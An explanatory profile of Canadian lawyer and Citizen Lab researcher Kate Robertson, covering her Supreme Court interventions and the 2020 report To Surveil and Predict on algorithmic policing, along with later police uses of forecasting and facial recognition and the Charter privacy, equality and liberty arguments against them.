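# Kate Robertson: Canadian criminal lawyer and Citizen Lab researcher on police technology

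## Who is Kate Robertson, and how did a criminal lawyer come to study police technology?

Kate Robertson is a Canadian lawyer and a senior research associate at the Citizen Lab, a University of Toronto research group that studies digital surveillance, security and human rights. She worked in Ontario as a criminal prosecutor and then as a defence lawyer. Her first Citizen Lab report appeared in 2019. Her best-known work is *To Surveil and Predict* (2020), which she wrote with the lawyers Cynthia Khoo and Yolanda Song. It studies algorithmic policing in Canada, meaning police use of software that automates surveillance or draws inferences from large amounts of data. She has since written on mercenary spyware, commercial software that governments buy to break secretly into phones. She has also written on lawful access, the Canadian name for the legal powers that let police and security agencies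 obtain communications and subscriber data.

The political scientist Ronald Deibert directs the Citizen Lab, which is part of the university's Munk School of Global Affairs & Public Policy. Its researchers combine political science, law, computer science and area studies to investigate digital espionage against civil society, document internet censorship and test the security of popular apps. Robertson works on the legal side. According to her Citizen Lab biography, *Kate Robertson*, she studies transparency and accountability in dealings between companies and state agencies over personal data.

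### Education and legal practice

Robertson holds a J.D., the professional law degree, from the University of Toronto. Best Lawyers' *Kate Robertson*, an entry in a commercial directory that recognises lawyers based on peer surveys, gives 2013 for the degree and 2014 for her admission to the Ontario bar. It is the only source for the degree's date, as the Citizen Lab's biographies confirm the degree without giving a year.

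She clerked for Justice Rosalie Silberman Abella at the Supreme Court of Canada, then practised criminal law. She told the podcast The Big Story in June 2019 that her first job in practice was as a provincial Crown prosecutor. No biography gives dates for the clerkship or the Crown work. By March 2019 she was working at Markson Law, a criminal defence firm in Toronto. If the directory's dates are right, all of this happened within about six years. Her author's note in *To Surveil and Predict* describes a trial and appeal practice that covered white-collar crime, sexual offences, and "computer-based investigations and crime".

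### Section 8 of the Charter, and what interveners do

The Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms is the part of the constitution that limits what governments and police may do. Section 8 protects everyone against unreasonable search or seizure. Canadian courts decide whether a police action counts as a search by asking whether the person had a reasonable expectation of privacy. According to the plain-language summary of the Supreme Court of Canada's *R. v. Mills* (2019), the person must actually have expected privacy, and most other people would have to agree that the thing should be private. The second, objective requirement concerns what people should be able to expect in Canadian society, so information can stay private even if someone else has seen it.

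If the expectation exists, police need authority to intrude, either from a judge (a warrant, for example) or directly from a statute. Otherwise, section 8 does not apply and police can proceed without either. Judges sometimes admit evidence even after finding that police breached section 8.

An intervener is a person or organisation that is not a party to a case but has the court's permission to make arguments in it. In each of the two Supreme Court cases in which Robertson acted, her client could file a written argument (a factum) of up to ten pages and speak for up to five minutes, but could not raise new issues or add evidence.

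### R. v. Jarvis

The court heard the two appeals five weeks apart in the spring of 2018. Ryan Jarvis, an Ontario high school teacher, had used a camera hidden in a pen to film female students in classrooms, hallways and other common areas, often aiming at their chests. Prosecutors charged him with voyeurism. The form of the offence that applied to him requires a secret observation or recording, a sexual purpose, and a victim in circumstances that give rise to a reasonable expectation of privacy.

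The trial judge acquitted him in 2015, finding that the students had a reasonable expectation of privacy but that the sexual purpose had not been proven beyond a reasonable doubt. In 2017 a majority of the Court of Appeal for Ontario upheld the acquittal for the opposite reasons, finding the sexual purpose proven but no reasonable expectation of privacy. One appeal judge dissented, which gave the Crown an automatic right of appeal. The only remaining question was whether students could expect not to be recorded in this way in the shared spaces of a school.

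Robertson and Matthew Gourlay acted for the Criminal Lawyers' Association in the Supreme Court of Canada case *Her Majesty the Queen v. Ryan Jarvis*. The association applied to intervene a day after the court admitted seven other organisations, including the federal and Ontario privacy commissioners. It filed its factum two weeks before the hearing on 20 April 2018, where the docket lists Gourlay to present the oral argument. Neither the docket nor the court's summary of the ruling describes the association's position.

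On 14 February 2019 all nine judges found Jarvis guilty. Chief Justice Richard Wagner, writing for six of them, held that courts must look at the whole situation, including the place, the manner of watching, any rules in force and the relationship between the people involved. It also matters whether someone looked or made a recording, since a recording captures more detail, lasts, and is easy to edit and share. According to the summary of the Supreme Court of Canada's *R. v. Jarvis* (2019), the majority rejected the idea that people must accept less privacy because technology has made it easier to invade. The majority relied on Charter cases, although Jarvis was a teacher and not a police officer. Justice Malcolm Rowe and two colleagues agreed on the verdict but objected to its use of Charter cases.

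The reasoning in *Jarvis* is relevant to police powers, although the case was about a criminal offence and did not rule on those powers directly. Licence plate readers and facial recognition also record people in places where anyone may look at them, and after *Jarvis* it is harder to argue that people lose their expectation of privacy just because others can see them.

### R. v. Mills

In the second case, a police officer in Newfoundland and Labrador created Facebook and Hotmail accounts in 2012 for "Leann", an invented 14-year-old girl. Sean Mills, who was 32 and claimed to be 23, wrote to her for two months, sent sexual material and arranged to meet her in a park, where police arrested him. They had saved the messages with screenshot software without a judge's authorisation. Mills argued that this breached section 8 and that the court should exclude the messages.

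The trial judge accepted part of the argument, holding that the officer could receive the messages but needed authorisation to capture them with the software. The judge still admitted the evidence and convicted the accused. The province's Court of Appeal held that police had not needed authorisation.

Robertson and Jill Presser represented the Samuelson-Glushko Canadian Internet Policy and Public Interest Clinic (CIPPIC), a law clinic at the University of Ottawa. Five of the nine interveners were attorneys general or public prosecutors, and a sixth was the Canadian Association of Chiefs of Police. Justice Abella, for whom Robertson had clerked, signed the order admitting them all. The Supreme Court of Canada's docket, *Sean Patrick Mills v. Her Majesty the Queen*, lists Presser to speak for the clinic on 25 May 2018.

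After the ruling, Presser told the technology site MobileSyrup that one-on-one electronic conversations should count as private because they can reveal core biographical information, even between people who have never met. Police need a wiretap authorisation to record a live telephone call, and the clinic saw no reason to treat typed conversation differently. Presser supported this position with a 2013 judgment in which Justice Abella compared text messages to speech, as Raymer reported in *No expectation of privacy in child-luring cases on the Internet, SCC rules* (2019). These were a client's arguments as described by Robertson's colleague, and they are not evidence of Robertson's personal views.

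The clinic did not get the rule it wanted. On 18 April 2019 all seven judges upheld the conviction, in four sets of reasons:

| Judges | Was there a reasonable expectation of privacy? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Brown, with Abella and Gascon | No | An adult cannot expect privacy online from a child he does not know, and police knew she was a stranger because they had invented her |
| Karakatsanis, with Wagner | No | Nobody can expect a message to stay private from its recipient, even if the recipient is an undercover officer |
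| Moldaver | No | Agreed with both |
| Martin | Yes | Police needed authorisation, but the evidence should stay in |

The difference between the first two rows matters more than the result, because Justice Brown's reasons cover one kind of relationship, while Justice Karakatsanis's would cover any written conversation with an undercover officer. Presser warned that Karakatsanis's reasons would have a "very chilling effect" if they became the law, but took comfort from how narrowly Brown had written. Interveners had also raised the concern that officers might pose as people someone would confide in. Karakatsanis noted this concern but left it undecided, as *What Was Equilibrium Like?* (2019), on the law blog Double Aspect, points out.

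### From stalkerware to police algorithms

Robertson's first report for the Citizen Lab was about private individuals who spy on their partners with stalkerware, phone apps that let one person secretly read another's messages, listen to their calls and follow their location. *Installing Fear*, which she wrote with Khoo and Deibert, examines whether using, creating, selling or distributing such software was legal in Canada, a question that courts, legislators and regulators had not yet looked at closely. The Citizen Lab published it on 12 June 2019, together with a companion study of the industry whose authors include Khoo and Deibert but not Robertson. The acknowledgements in *Installing Fear* credit another lawyer, Lex Gill, with leading the project's initial stages.

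Robertson and her co-authors concluded that existing law already covered most of it. Buying or selling spyware that is primarily useful for secretly intercepting private communications is likely a crime. A victim can sue the person who installed it for invasion of privacy or breach of confidence, among other grounds. Federal privacy law probably makes the vendors' business unlawful too, although the authors found three possible loopholes and asked the privacy commissioner or legislators to close them. They also asked app stores to rewrite their rules, because many of them protect the "user", which a reader could take to mean the stalker who operates the app rather than the person whose phone it is on.

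Few reported cases of this sort had reached Canadian courts, and the vendors seemed to operate without trouble from police or regulators. Robertson went further on The Big Story, saying the team had not found a single criminal case about the use, development or sale of these products. Yet six of the eight companies the researchers examined had advertised, in some form, that their products could monitor a spouse or partner. The researchers recommended training and resources for police and regulators, closer scrutiny of the market and some law reform. A complication throughout the report is that many of the apps are sold for watching children or employees, and abusers repurpose them.

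Asked in the same interview what she had seen in the courts, Robertson recalled that when she was a prosecutor, abuse using technology sometimes appeared in the facts of an assault or a threat. The court would hear about it as an aggravating circumstance, but it would not necessarily lead to a separate charge. She was not explaining why she took up research.

By then she was already involved with policing algorithms. On 22 March 2019 the Law Commission of Ontario, the Citizen Lab, the university's International Human Rights Program (IHRP) and the Criminal Lawyers' Association held a one-day symposium in Toronto on automated decisions in criminal justice. The commission called it the first Canadian multidisciplinary forum on the subject. The commission's briefing package, *Automated Decision-Making in the Criminal Justice System* (2019), drew most of its examples from the United States and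 warned that Canada had no legal framework to guide the use of such systems.

Khoo and Song spoke at the symposium in the morning about current and potential uses of AI in Canadian criminal law, on a panel with a member of the Toronto Police Service. Robertson spoke after lunch about legal rights, alongside Presser, Jonathan Rudin of Aboriginal Legal Services and a Crown lawyer. The programme lists her affiliation as Markson Law, not the Citizen Lab. The organisers barred participants from attributing remarks to speakers, so there is no public account of what she said. Eighteen months later, *To Surveil and Predict* thanked the symposium's participants for their views.

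### Khoo and Song

All three authors researched and wrote the 2020 report, but Khoo and Song collected the primary data. Khoo earned her J.D. at the University of Victoria and a master's degree in law and technology at the University of Ottawa. While in Ottawa, she was a junior lawyer for CIPPIC and represented the clinic before the Supreme Court. She has been a research fellow at the Citizen Lab since 2018, according to Citizen Lab's *Cynthia Khoo*. From 2021 to 2024 she also worked on algorithmic discrimination and the surveillance of workers at Georgetown Law's Center on Privacy & Technology in Washington. A speaker's biography from the legal publisher Lancaster House gives her current title as senior fellow.

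Song came to the report from the IHRP, where she had been a research fellow and stayed on as an unpaid research associate. She has a J.D. from the University of Toronto, and in 2020 she was a civil litigator at the Toronto firm Stevenson Whelton. Her Citizen Lab page, *Yolanda Song*, lists the 2020 report and a short explainer on it, but no current position.

### Robertson's current roles

Robertson was a research fellow in September 2020 and later became a senior research associate. IAPP's *Kate Robertson*, a speaker profile from an association of privacy professionals, lists the newer title beside talks from 2023 and 2024. This weakly suggests that she had the title by 2024, but such profiles are often updated afterwards. In 2026, the Citizen Lab also called her a "senior researcher" in notices of her testimony to a Senate committee. According to the Citizen Lab's publication list, her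 first numbered report there as sole author dates from June 2025. She wrote the 2019 and 2020 reports with others.

Sources conflict on whether she still practises law. Her Citizen Lab and Munk School biographies both refer to her "former experience" as a criminal lawyer. But Best Lawyers recognises her for criminal defence in its 2027 Canadian edition and lists her at Markson Law, and an undated page from the firm describes her practice in the present tense. That page also says she has argued at every level of court, including the Supreme Court, though the dockets in *Jarvis* and *Mills* list her colleagues as the speakers. The Citizen Lab's account is more likely to be right, because it employs her and she now presents its work in public, while law firm pages and directories can go out of date. The Law Society of Ontario, which licenses the province's lawyers, would be the authority on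 her status.

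## What did the 2020 report find Canadian police using, and what do they use now?

When *To Surveil and Predict* came out in September 2020, police in Vancouver were using software to forecast burglaries, and police in Saskatoon were helping to build a model to predict which children might go missing. Robertson, Khoo and Song found no other Canadian service that confirmed using or developing predictive policing, the part of algorithmic policing that forecasts where crime may occur or who may be involved in it. Tools such as licence plate readers and facial recognition were in much wider use. Since then, Vancouver has extended its forecasts to car theft, the Saskatoon project has finished, and Edmonton has tried facial recognition on officers' body cameras.

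### How the authors gathered their evidence

The Citizen Lab and the IHRP ran the investigation together. Khoo and Song, who collected the primary data, conducted the police interviews.

In November 2018, Robertson and her colleagues filed freedom of information requests with 24 public bodies: ten municipal and regional police services, seven provincial ministries and seven federal bodies, including the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), the national force. They also held eight interviews with nine people, four from law enforcement and five who were lawyers, advocates or community service providers. They did not attempt a wider consultation with vulnerable people because they felt unable to carry it out responsibly. They also drew on police board minutes, procurement notices and news reports.

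Deibert supervised the work and reviewed it with three colleagues from the two host institutions. The ten outside reviewers were academics, lawyers and civil liberties advocates, none of whom worked for a police service. They included Jill Presser, Robertson's co-counsel in *Mills*.

Nearly every request led to negotiations, in which officials tried to narrow its scope or asked for fees that the authors often found exorbitant. Several requests were still open when the report came out. Other agencies claimed investigative privilege, which lets police keep a law enforcement technique secret if the public does not know about it and disclosure could help offenders defeat it. Police must justify the claim case by case, but the authors had no time to appeal, so no privacy commissioner reviewed these refusals. Some forces cited commercial confidentiality instead, according to The Logic's *Research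 group calls for pause on emerging use of algorithmic policing*.

The authors asked the Toronto Police Service for facial recognition records from a period that included March 2018, when the service bought a facial recognition system. Toronto police spent $451,718 on the system but gave the authors no records of it, and the public learned of the purchase only in May 2019. A lack of records of a tool in a particular city is therefore weak evidence that police there did not have it.

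### Three kinds of tool

The 2020 report groups the tools it found by what the software does. Location-focused tools look for patterns in past police data to forecast where and when crime may happen. Person-focused tools try to identify people who are likely to be involved in crime, or score the risk that a known person poses. Both are forms of predictive policing. The report uses the term "algorithmic surveillance" for tools that collect and process data automatically without necessarily predicting anything.

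### Vancouver's burglary forecasts

The Vancouver Police Department developed its location-focused system with academic researchers and the company Latitude Geographics. GeoDASH is strictly the name of the map that shows officers the forecasts, and the algorithm behind it has no name. The department tested the system on residential break-ins from April to September 2016. It announced regular use in *Vancouver police adopt new technology to predict property crime* (2017) and credited the pilot with contributing to a substantial drop in those crimes. Break-ins can fall for other reasons, so the drop alone does not show that the forecasts worked.

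The algorithm uses the type, coordinates, date and time of each past crime. Police enter only crimes that the public reported, and leave out any that officers see on patrol. Special Constable Ryan Prox, who ran the programme, told Khoo and Song that he wanted to avoid even the appearance of police bias. According to Prox, crimes reported by the public make up about 90% of property-crime data.

The software uses these records to produce six forecasts for every two-hour window of the day. Each forecast marks a square on the map, 100 or 500 metres across. If a square falls inside an "exclusionary zone", the software replaces it with the next riskiest location. The only such zone was the Downtown Eastside, a poor neighbourhood where the department worried about over-policing.

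Uniformed officers in marked cars then patrol the chosen squares to deter burglars. According to an internal document, they also monitor laneways and look out for known offenders entering the area. The department may also ask neighbourhood block watches to be more alert. Prox said officers are taught that they may not use a forecast as grounds for a street check, in which police stop and question someone. During the pilot, the department tried to measure whether street checks increased inside the forecast squares, but there were too few checks to tell.

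The Tyee (2020) reported that Khoo considered Vancouver unusually careful and open, but the researchers could not confirm that written policies and training supported the precautions. Much of the public account of these safeguards therefore depends on one interview with the official in charge. Prox also told the researchers that it would be ethically "reprehensible" to move towards forecasts about individuals.

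The forecasts have since expanded. Prox (2024) wrote in *Beyond expectations*, an article in the police trade magazine Blue Line, that patrol officers could open them on their in-car computers for residential and commercial break-ins, theft from cars and theft of cars. GeoDASH also showed live emergency calls, recent crimes within 300 metres of the car, and gang activity. District commanders could mark "priority patrol zones" based on their own decisions rather than a forecast, and these zones turn yellow and then flash red if officers neglect them. Prox did not mention the exclusionary zone or the rule on street checks, so it is unclear from the article whether they still apply.

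In a piece dated January 2025, VertiGIS, one of the companies behind GeoDASH, described the software as in use. Esri Canada, another supplier, quotes a property-crime constable in *Empowering Vancouver Police*, an undated promotional case study. The constable compares clusters of break-ins with the methods of known offenders to pick out persons of interest. Officers can therefore use GeoDASH to help identify people, even though its algorithm forecasts only places.

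### A model of missing children in Saskatchewan

In November 2015 the Saskatoon Police Service, the University of Saskatchewan and the provincial government set up the Saskatchewan Police Predictive Analytics Lab at Saskatoon police headquarters. Its researchers studied risk factors and behaviour among missing young people to build a model that would identify children and teenagers at risk of going missing. The model was intended for social service agencies, which could step in early. *To Surveil and Predict* classed it as person-focused, although it was meant to identify possible victims, not suspects.

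The lab removed personal identifiers from the police data it analysed, according to *Predictive analytics*, the University of Saskatchewan's announcement of the lab's launch. Agencies using the finished model would still have to apply it to real children. Some had already tested it on their own records and sent comments to the lab, an arrangement that kept their records from the police.

In February 2020 the lab was still working only with Saskatoon police data, but an agreement was to add data from the province's other municipal forces and its RCMP division. The lab intended to include social media data eventually. It also planned to expand well beyond child protection and study repeat and violent offenders, domestic violence, the opioid crisis, and people with mental illness who had come into conflict with the justice system. A lab representative told Khoo that, with enough money and infrastructure,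 the same work could have taken place outside the police in a "Community Solutions Lab".

The University of Saskatchewan's forensic research centre lists the missing-persons project as completed. According to its page, *Missing Person Project*, the centre's role included designing a framework for evaluating the work. The page gives no evaluation results and no sign that any agency adopted the model, so "completed" may mean only that the research ended.

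### The chat-room tool

The most serious allegation in the report concerns the ICAC Child On-line Protection System (ICACCOPS), a tool for investigating internet crimes against children. The authors learned about it in informal consultations, not from the records they had requested. They were told that the Ontario Provincial Police (OPP) may have designed the tool, and that an American operator now ran it and gave Canadian investigators access.

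Sources for the 2020 report said that ICACCOPS scans online chat rooms, keeps them open so that messages do not disappear when a conversation ends, and copies the messages into a database that police can search. It appeared to reach password-protected rooms and conversations between as few as two people. The OPP and the Waterloo Regional Police Service had reportedly used it without a warrant.

Intercepting private communications without lawful authority is a crime in Canada, and police normally need a wiretap authorisation. The Supreme Court has described interception as a technology inserting itself into a communication in real time. The authors argued that a tool that did this would likely meet the definition if the OPP had continuing access to it. Using messages that someone else intercepted unlawfully can be a separate offence, even in a criminal investigation. The database was American-run,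 which complicated the question, but the authors thought that knowingly relying on foreign interceptions would still raise serious problems under section 8 of the Charter.

In one Ontario case, a prosecutor reportedly conceded that the technique was an interception but planned to argue that police needed no authorisation because the chats were "open source", meaning publicly available. The 2020 report expressed doubt that the term could describe a password-protected room with two people in it. *Mills* would not settle the question, because the undercover officer there was a party to the conversation, whereas ICACCOPS reportedly collected conversations between other people. The Crown dropped the case before a judge ruled.

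The evidence is much thinner here than for Vancouver. An American government funding record confirms that a tool of this name supports investigations of chat rooms. The claims about warrantless use in Ontario come from unnamed sources, so *To Surveil and Predict* says only that the two forces "may be" intercepting communications unlawfully.

### Calgary, Toronto and unused capabilities

The Calgary Police Service bought a licence from the American data company Palantir in 2012 for $1.4 million. It used Palantir's Gotham product to connect its records and show links between people, places, vehicles and incidents, but had not turned on the forecasting features. The records covered victims and witnesses as well as suspects, and for suspects they could include religious affiliation.

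However, the service did use the results for social network analysis. Staff moved the networks they had built in Palantir into IBM's i2 Analyst's Notebook, which ranks the most central people in a group. In a 2014 draft privacy assessment, police acknowledged that Palantir could falsely associate innocent people with criminals. The draft proposed a dedicated body to oversee the system, but that body was not operating when Khoo and Song interviewed a Calgary police member in 2019.

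Toronto police had IBM software that can forecast crime but said they used it only for reports and statistics, partly because of limited resources. They had also worked since at least 2016 with Environics Analytics, a marketing data firm. Richard Boire, a senior vice-president there, wrote in 2018 of a model that predicts an area's crime level from the previous year's crime rate and residents' age, income and housing. Police used the model to help decide how many officers to assign to the area over the next 12 months. A law enforcement representative nevertheless told Khoo and Song that Toronto did not use algorithmic predictive policing. Boire's account sounds like a simple form of it, and the 2020 report does not resolve the conflict.

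The table sets out how police were using the main systems at the time of the 2020 report:

| Police service | System | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Vancouver | GeoDASH | Forecasting break-ins and directing patrols |
| Saskatoon | Missing-persons model | In development, with some testing by social agencies |
| OPP and Waterloo | ICACCOPS | Reportedly searching chats without a warrant |
| Calgary | Palantir Gotham | Linking records, with forecasting switched off |
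| Calgary | IBM i2 Analyst's Notebook | Ranking people in social networks |
| Toronto | IBM Cognos and SPSS | Reports and statistics only, according to police |
| Calgary and Toronto | NEC facial recognition | Searching mug shots |
| Ottawa | NEC facial recognition | Tested for three months, ending in March 2019 |

### Edmonton's facial recognition cameras

In early 2020 Edmonton's police planned to search their mug shots with facial recognition, and they now do so with NEC's software, according to the Edmonton Police Service's *Facial Recognition*. In February 2020 they admitted that some employees had used Clearview AI, an American service that had collected about 3 billion images from the internet, after previously denying it. Jill Clayton, then Alberta's privacy commissioner, said police had not been forthcoming and that the use came to light only after a data breach at Clearview, according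 to her office's *Commissioner Comments on Edmonton Police Service's Use of Clearview AI's Facial Recognition* (2020).

The body-camera trial went further than a mug-shot search, which starts with a picture from an investigation, because the cameras checked anyone who came near an officer who was recording. The trial began on 3 December 2025 and involved up to 50 officers until the end of the month, according to The Record's *Canadian police department trials facial recognition body cameras*. Axon Enterprise, an American police equipment company, made the cameras. Acting Superintendent Kurt Martin said in Global News' *Need to do things differently* that Edmonton was the first police service in the world to test Axon's system.

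Officers were to switch the cameras on only when investigating or enforcing the law. The facial recognition software then ran in the background and sent images of people nearby to a cloud service without notifying the wearer, according to Malwarebytes' *Canadian police trialing facial recognition bodycams* (2025). Officers trained in facial recognition reviewed the possible matches.

The system compared faces with a watch list. Martin said police had attached a flag or caution to 6,341 people and would also look for suspects wanted on warrants for serious crimes. Later reports put the list at about 7,000 "high-risk offenders", a figure that may combine the two groups. Police hoped to arrest more people with outstanding warrants and to protect officers and the public. Martin said the technology would not replace human investigators, according to a police release carried by Municipal Information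 Network (2025).

Axon ruled out facial recognition on its body cameras in 2019, and the 2020 report cited that decision as a sign of how risky the technology was. Axon's chief executive has since told the Associated Press that the technology had become much more accurate and was ready for a real-world trial. The criminologist Temitope Oriola told the AP that Edmonton police had a sometimes "frosty" relationship with Indigenous and Black residents, and that it remained to be seen whether the cameras would make policing safer.

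Alberta's current privacy commissioner, Diane McLeod, objected as soon as the trial began. Police had sent her a privacy impact assessment, which sets out a project's privacy risks and safeguards, but had not waited for her response. According to Biometric Update's *Edmonton police failed to get approval for FRT trial*, McLeod said police needed her approval first, while police said the law required them only to carry out and submit the assessment at the trial stage. The Edmonton Police Commission, the civilian body that oversees the service, had reviewed the plan in September 2025 and raised no objection.

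CBC News' *Edmonton police emails, documents provide new information on Canada-first AI facial recognition* (13 April 2026) reported that the Israeli company Corsight AI had supplied the recognition model. A "critical fault" had stopped the matching for a week, and police had asked for three more weeks in January, although it was unclear whether they got them. The records also raised concerns about wording that could allow the sharing of sensitive data, according to Taproot Edmonton's *Headlines* (2026). In England, Essex Police had paused their use of Corsight's model after an initial assessment indicated possible demographic bias.

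Robertson told the CBC that Edmonton's police trial of facial recognition on body cameras was "likely the most high risk algorithmic surveillance program that I have observed" in Canada, according to Citizen Lab's *Edmonton Police Trial AI Facial Recognition Bodycams* (2026). She had studied such technology for nearly a decade. She also argued that the trial had no legal basis, according to Biometric Update's *Corsight revealed as facial recognition supplier for Canadian police bodycam trial*. Ben Henderson, who chairs the police commission, disagreed. In their privacy assessment, police accepted that the Charter limits how they may collect biometric data, but maintained that they could lawfully use facial recognition on body cameras under strict controls.

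In April 2026 McLeod's review was still open. Henderson expected police to publish a report on the trial before taking any further action, so there were no public results yet on the system's accuracy or its effect on arrests. The RCMP was testing Axon software that drafts police reports from body-camera audio but said it would not try the company's facial recognition, according to National Post's *RCMP quietly testing AI-drafted reports from body camera audio* (2026).

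By October 2026, Edmonton police were also using AI software from the company Zencity to monitor what residents say online, according to *Edmonton police using AI tool to monitor public's social media* (Boothby, 2026). Police describe the software as a way to gather feedback and improve public trust.

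## Why do Robertson and her co-authors say algorithmic policing threatens Charter rights?

Robertson, Khoo and Song argue that these tools particularly threaten the Charter's protections against unreasonable search (section 8) and arbitrary detention (section 9), and its guarantee of equality (section 15). They call their analysis "prospective" because the public record of what police used was incomplete and courts had not yet ruled on much of the technology. They reason from Canadian rulings on older techniques and from American and British experience with the newer ones.

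### Privacy: when scanning or re-using data becomes a search

Robertson and her co-authors begin their privacy argument by rejecting the common police assumption that officers may collect anything a member of the public could see. In *R. v. Wise* (1992) and *Jarvis*, the Supreme Court of Canada recognised that people keep some privacy outside their homes. In *R. v. Spencer* (2014), it held that police need a warrant to learn which subscriber is behind an internet address, partly because people expect a degree of anonymity online. People in a crowd are visible but usually anonymous, and facial recognition can identify them.

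Robertson and her co-authors also start from the premise that people who share information for one purpose do not thereby give it to the police. They draw this from cases such as *R. v. Marakah* (2017), on text messages. They also cite the federal privacy commissioner's 2013 finding that government officials broke the Privacy Act by collecting information from the personal Facebook page of Cindy Blackstock, an Indigenous rights activist. The Act applied even though her posts were publicly visible.

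Finally, a collection of data can reveal far more than any single item in it. Months of sightings of a car, for example, can show where its driver sleeps, worships and sees a doctor. If these arguments are right, systematic scanning may be a search even when each item was in plain view. Police would then generally need reasonable grounds and a judge's prior approval, a rule that goes back to *Hunter v. Southam* (1984). Gathering data on everyone in the hope of finding evidence of a crime could hardly meet that standard.

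Old police files raise a different problem, because police already hold them lawfully. Robertson and her co-authors argue that section 8 also covers what police do with information after they obtain it, citing *Wakeling v. United States of America* (2014) and *R. v. Reeves* (2018). Running facial recognition over a mug-shot collection yields information that the photographs alone did not. British Columbia's privacy commissioner reached a similar conclusion under provincial law in 2012, finding that police needed court authorisation to identify people with the public car insurer's facial recognition system for driver's licence photographs.

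Under the "Hub" model, police, schools, health providers and social services discuss people they consider at risk, and record factors such as suspected mental illness, missed school and poverty. Robertson and her colleagues also argue that a teacher or social worker who regularly gathers such information for police could count as a police agent under the law. Section 8 would then bind that person too, although only law enforcement can apply for a warrant.

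The RCMP, by contrast, maintains that it may monitor social media posts because they are publicly available. No ruling cited in the 2020 report decides whether police may do so with automated tools, and *Mills* shows that the court does not protect every online exchange. A 2025 Alberta decision, *Clearview AI Inc. v. Alberta*, does not answer the section 8 question either, because it arose from the company's dispute with the province's privacy commissioner, not from a police search.

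In the Canadian Human Rights Commission's *Algorithms in policing*, Robertson said the usefulness of the tools, which police also cite in their defence, "is not enough to justify a practice that infringes on human rights". She compared the tools with wiretaps. Police could learn a great deal by listening to private conversations, but they may not do so routinely and must first show a judge why it is legally necessary. The comparison fits facial recognition and social media monitoring well, but it fits burglary forecasts less well because a map of past break-ins does not intrude on an identifiable person in the same way. The stronger objections to those forecasts concern equality and liberty.

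### Equality: how biased records produce biased forecasts

Section 15 forbids government action that, in purpose or effect, draws a distinction on a ground such as race, sex or disability and perpetuates disadvantage. The Supreme Court made clear in *Andrews v. Law Society of British Columbia* (1989) and *R. v. Kapp* (2008) that claimants need not prove anyone intended to discriminate, so a rule that looks neutral can breach section 15 through its results.

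Robertson and her co-authors argue that algorithmic policing threatens equality rights because police records show where police looked and what they chose to write down, rather than where crime happened. They cite the Ontario Human Rights Commission's finding that, between 2008 and 2013, Black people appeared in a set of police contact cards at three times their share of the population. Records can also understate crimes against groups whose complaints police have neglected. Software trained on such records will reproduce both patterns. Deleting race from the data does not solve this, since postal codes and similar details can stand in for race.

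The forecasts can then shape the next set of records. Here is an illustration with invented numbers. Two districts, North and South, each have 100 offences a year. Police send six patrols to North and four to South, and every patrol records ten offences. The records now show 60 offences in North and 40 in South, although crime is equal. What happens next depends on how police use the figures:

| Year | Patrols follow each district's share of recorded crime | One patrol a year moves to the "worse" district |
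|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 and 4 patrols record 60 and 40 offences | 6 and 4 patrols record 60 and 40 offences |
| 2 | 6 and 4 patrols record 60 and 40 offences | 7 and 3 patrols record 70 and 30 offences |
| 3 | 6 and 4 patrols record 60 and 40 offences | 8 and 2 patrols record 80 and 20 offences |

The original error persists under the proportional rule and grows under the other, where each year's figures seem to confirm the previous decision. This can happen even if nobody acts from prejudice after the first year. The example assumes that only patrols record crime and that patrols do not deter it, so it shows how a feedback loop can arise but not how large one would be in a real city.

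Some police acknowledge the feedback loop. A member of Calgary's force told Khoo and Song that proactive work in an area "will skew the data". Vancouver decided to use only crimes reported by the public, which breaks the most direct link in the loop because extra patrols no longer add records by themselves. Robertson and her co-authors reply that some communities report crime less often than others, or find that police take their reports less seriously.

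Most of their evidence that this happens in practice is American. Rashida Richardson, Jason Schultz and Kate Crawford found in 2019 that at least nine US jurisdictions had probably trained predictive systems on data from periods of unlawful or biased policing. In 2016, Kristian Lum and William Isaac applied the algorithm behind PredPol, a commercial forecasting product, to drug offences in Oakland, California. The algorithm would have targeted Black people at about twice the rate of white people, although the two groups used drugs at roughly equal rates.

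Robertson and her co-authors argue that software applying one rule to everyone is not necessarily fairer than biased officers' hunches, because it learns from those same officers' decisions. They say it also gives those decisions a misleading look of objectivity, which they call "math-washing". They also cite COMPAS, an American tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. Its maker designed it to be equally accurate for Black and white defendants, but it wrongly rated Black defendants as high risk more often, so whether a tool is "less biased" depends on which kind of error one counts.

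This answer is only partial, because the Oakland study compared the forecasts with estimated drug use, not with where officers would have gone unaided. A biased forecast could still be better than officers' own choices. Robertson and her co-authors cite a 2019 review that found only four empirical studies of predictive policing, all of which examined its benefits without measuring harms, so the evidence did not establish the optimistic view either.

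Algorithmic discrimination would be hard to prove in court. In *Ewert v. Canada* (2018), an Indigenous prisoner challenged risk assessment tools that the federal prison service used. After 18 years of litigation, the Supreme Court rejected his section 15 claim because the evidence did not show that the tools overestimated Indigenous prisoners' risk. Robertson and colleagues suggest that lawmakers consider reversing the burden of proof, so that the state, which has the data, would have to show that its algorithm does not discriminate.

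A reviewer on the law review site Jotwell recommended the 2020 report to equality scholars and praised its methods and its attention to poverty as well as race. Poor people use more government services, so agencies hold more data about them. The reviewer also noted that Canadian institutions have not commonly collected data broken down by race, which makes a section 15 claim hard to prove. The reviewer considered the report's policy proposals broader and more preventive than litigation tactics.

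A 2026 Supreme Court ruling, *Quebec (Attorney General) v. Kanyinda*, helps the argument in one respect. Eight judges accepted that it is important to consider how grounds of discrimination combine, according to *Outlook* (2026), a newsletter from the Asper Centre, a constitutional rights centre at the University of Toronto. A claimant may be able to rely on harm to a subgroup, such as women who are also refugee claimants, which could help challenges to software that sorts people by many traits at once. Claimants still need evidence, and the judges disagreed about how far the approach should go.

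### Liberty: why a forecast is not suspicion of a person

In *R. v. Mann* (2004), the Supreme Court held that police may briefly detain someone for investigation if they have reasonable grounds to suspect that person of involvement in a crime. A detention without such grounds is generally arbitrary and breaches section 9. In *R. v. Chehil* (2013), the court required officers to base suspicion on objective facts that a judge can examine in light of all the circumstances. Under *R. v. Kang-Brown* (2008), generalised suspicion, such as suspicion of everyone in a certain place, is not enough.

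A location forecast fails this test almost by definition. If software marks a city block as a likely site of a burglary tonight, the forecast applies equally to the burglar, residents and passersby, so it gives an officer no reason to single out any of them. A personal risk score usually reflects how other people with similar records behaved, even though it looks more specific. Robertson said in National Magazine's *Algorithmic policing in Canada* that the tools produce "very generalized statistical guesses" rather than concrete predictions.

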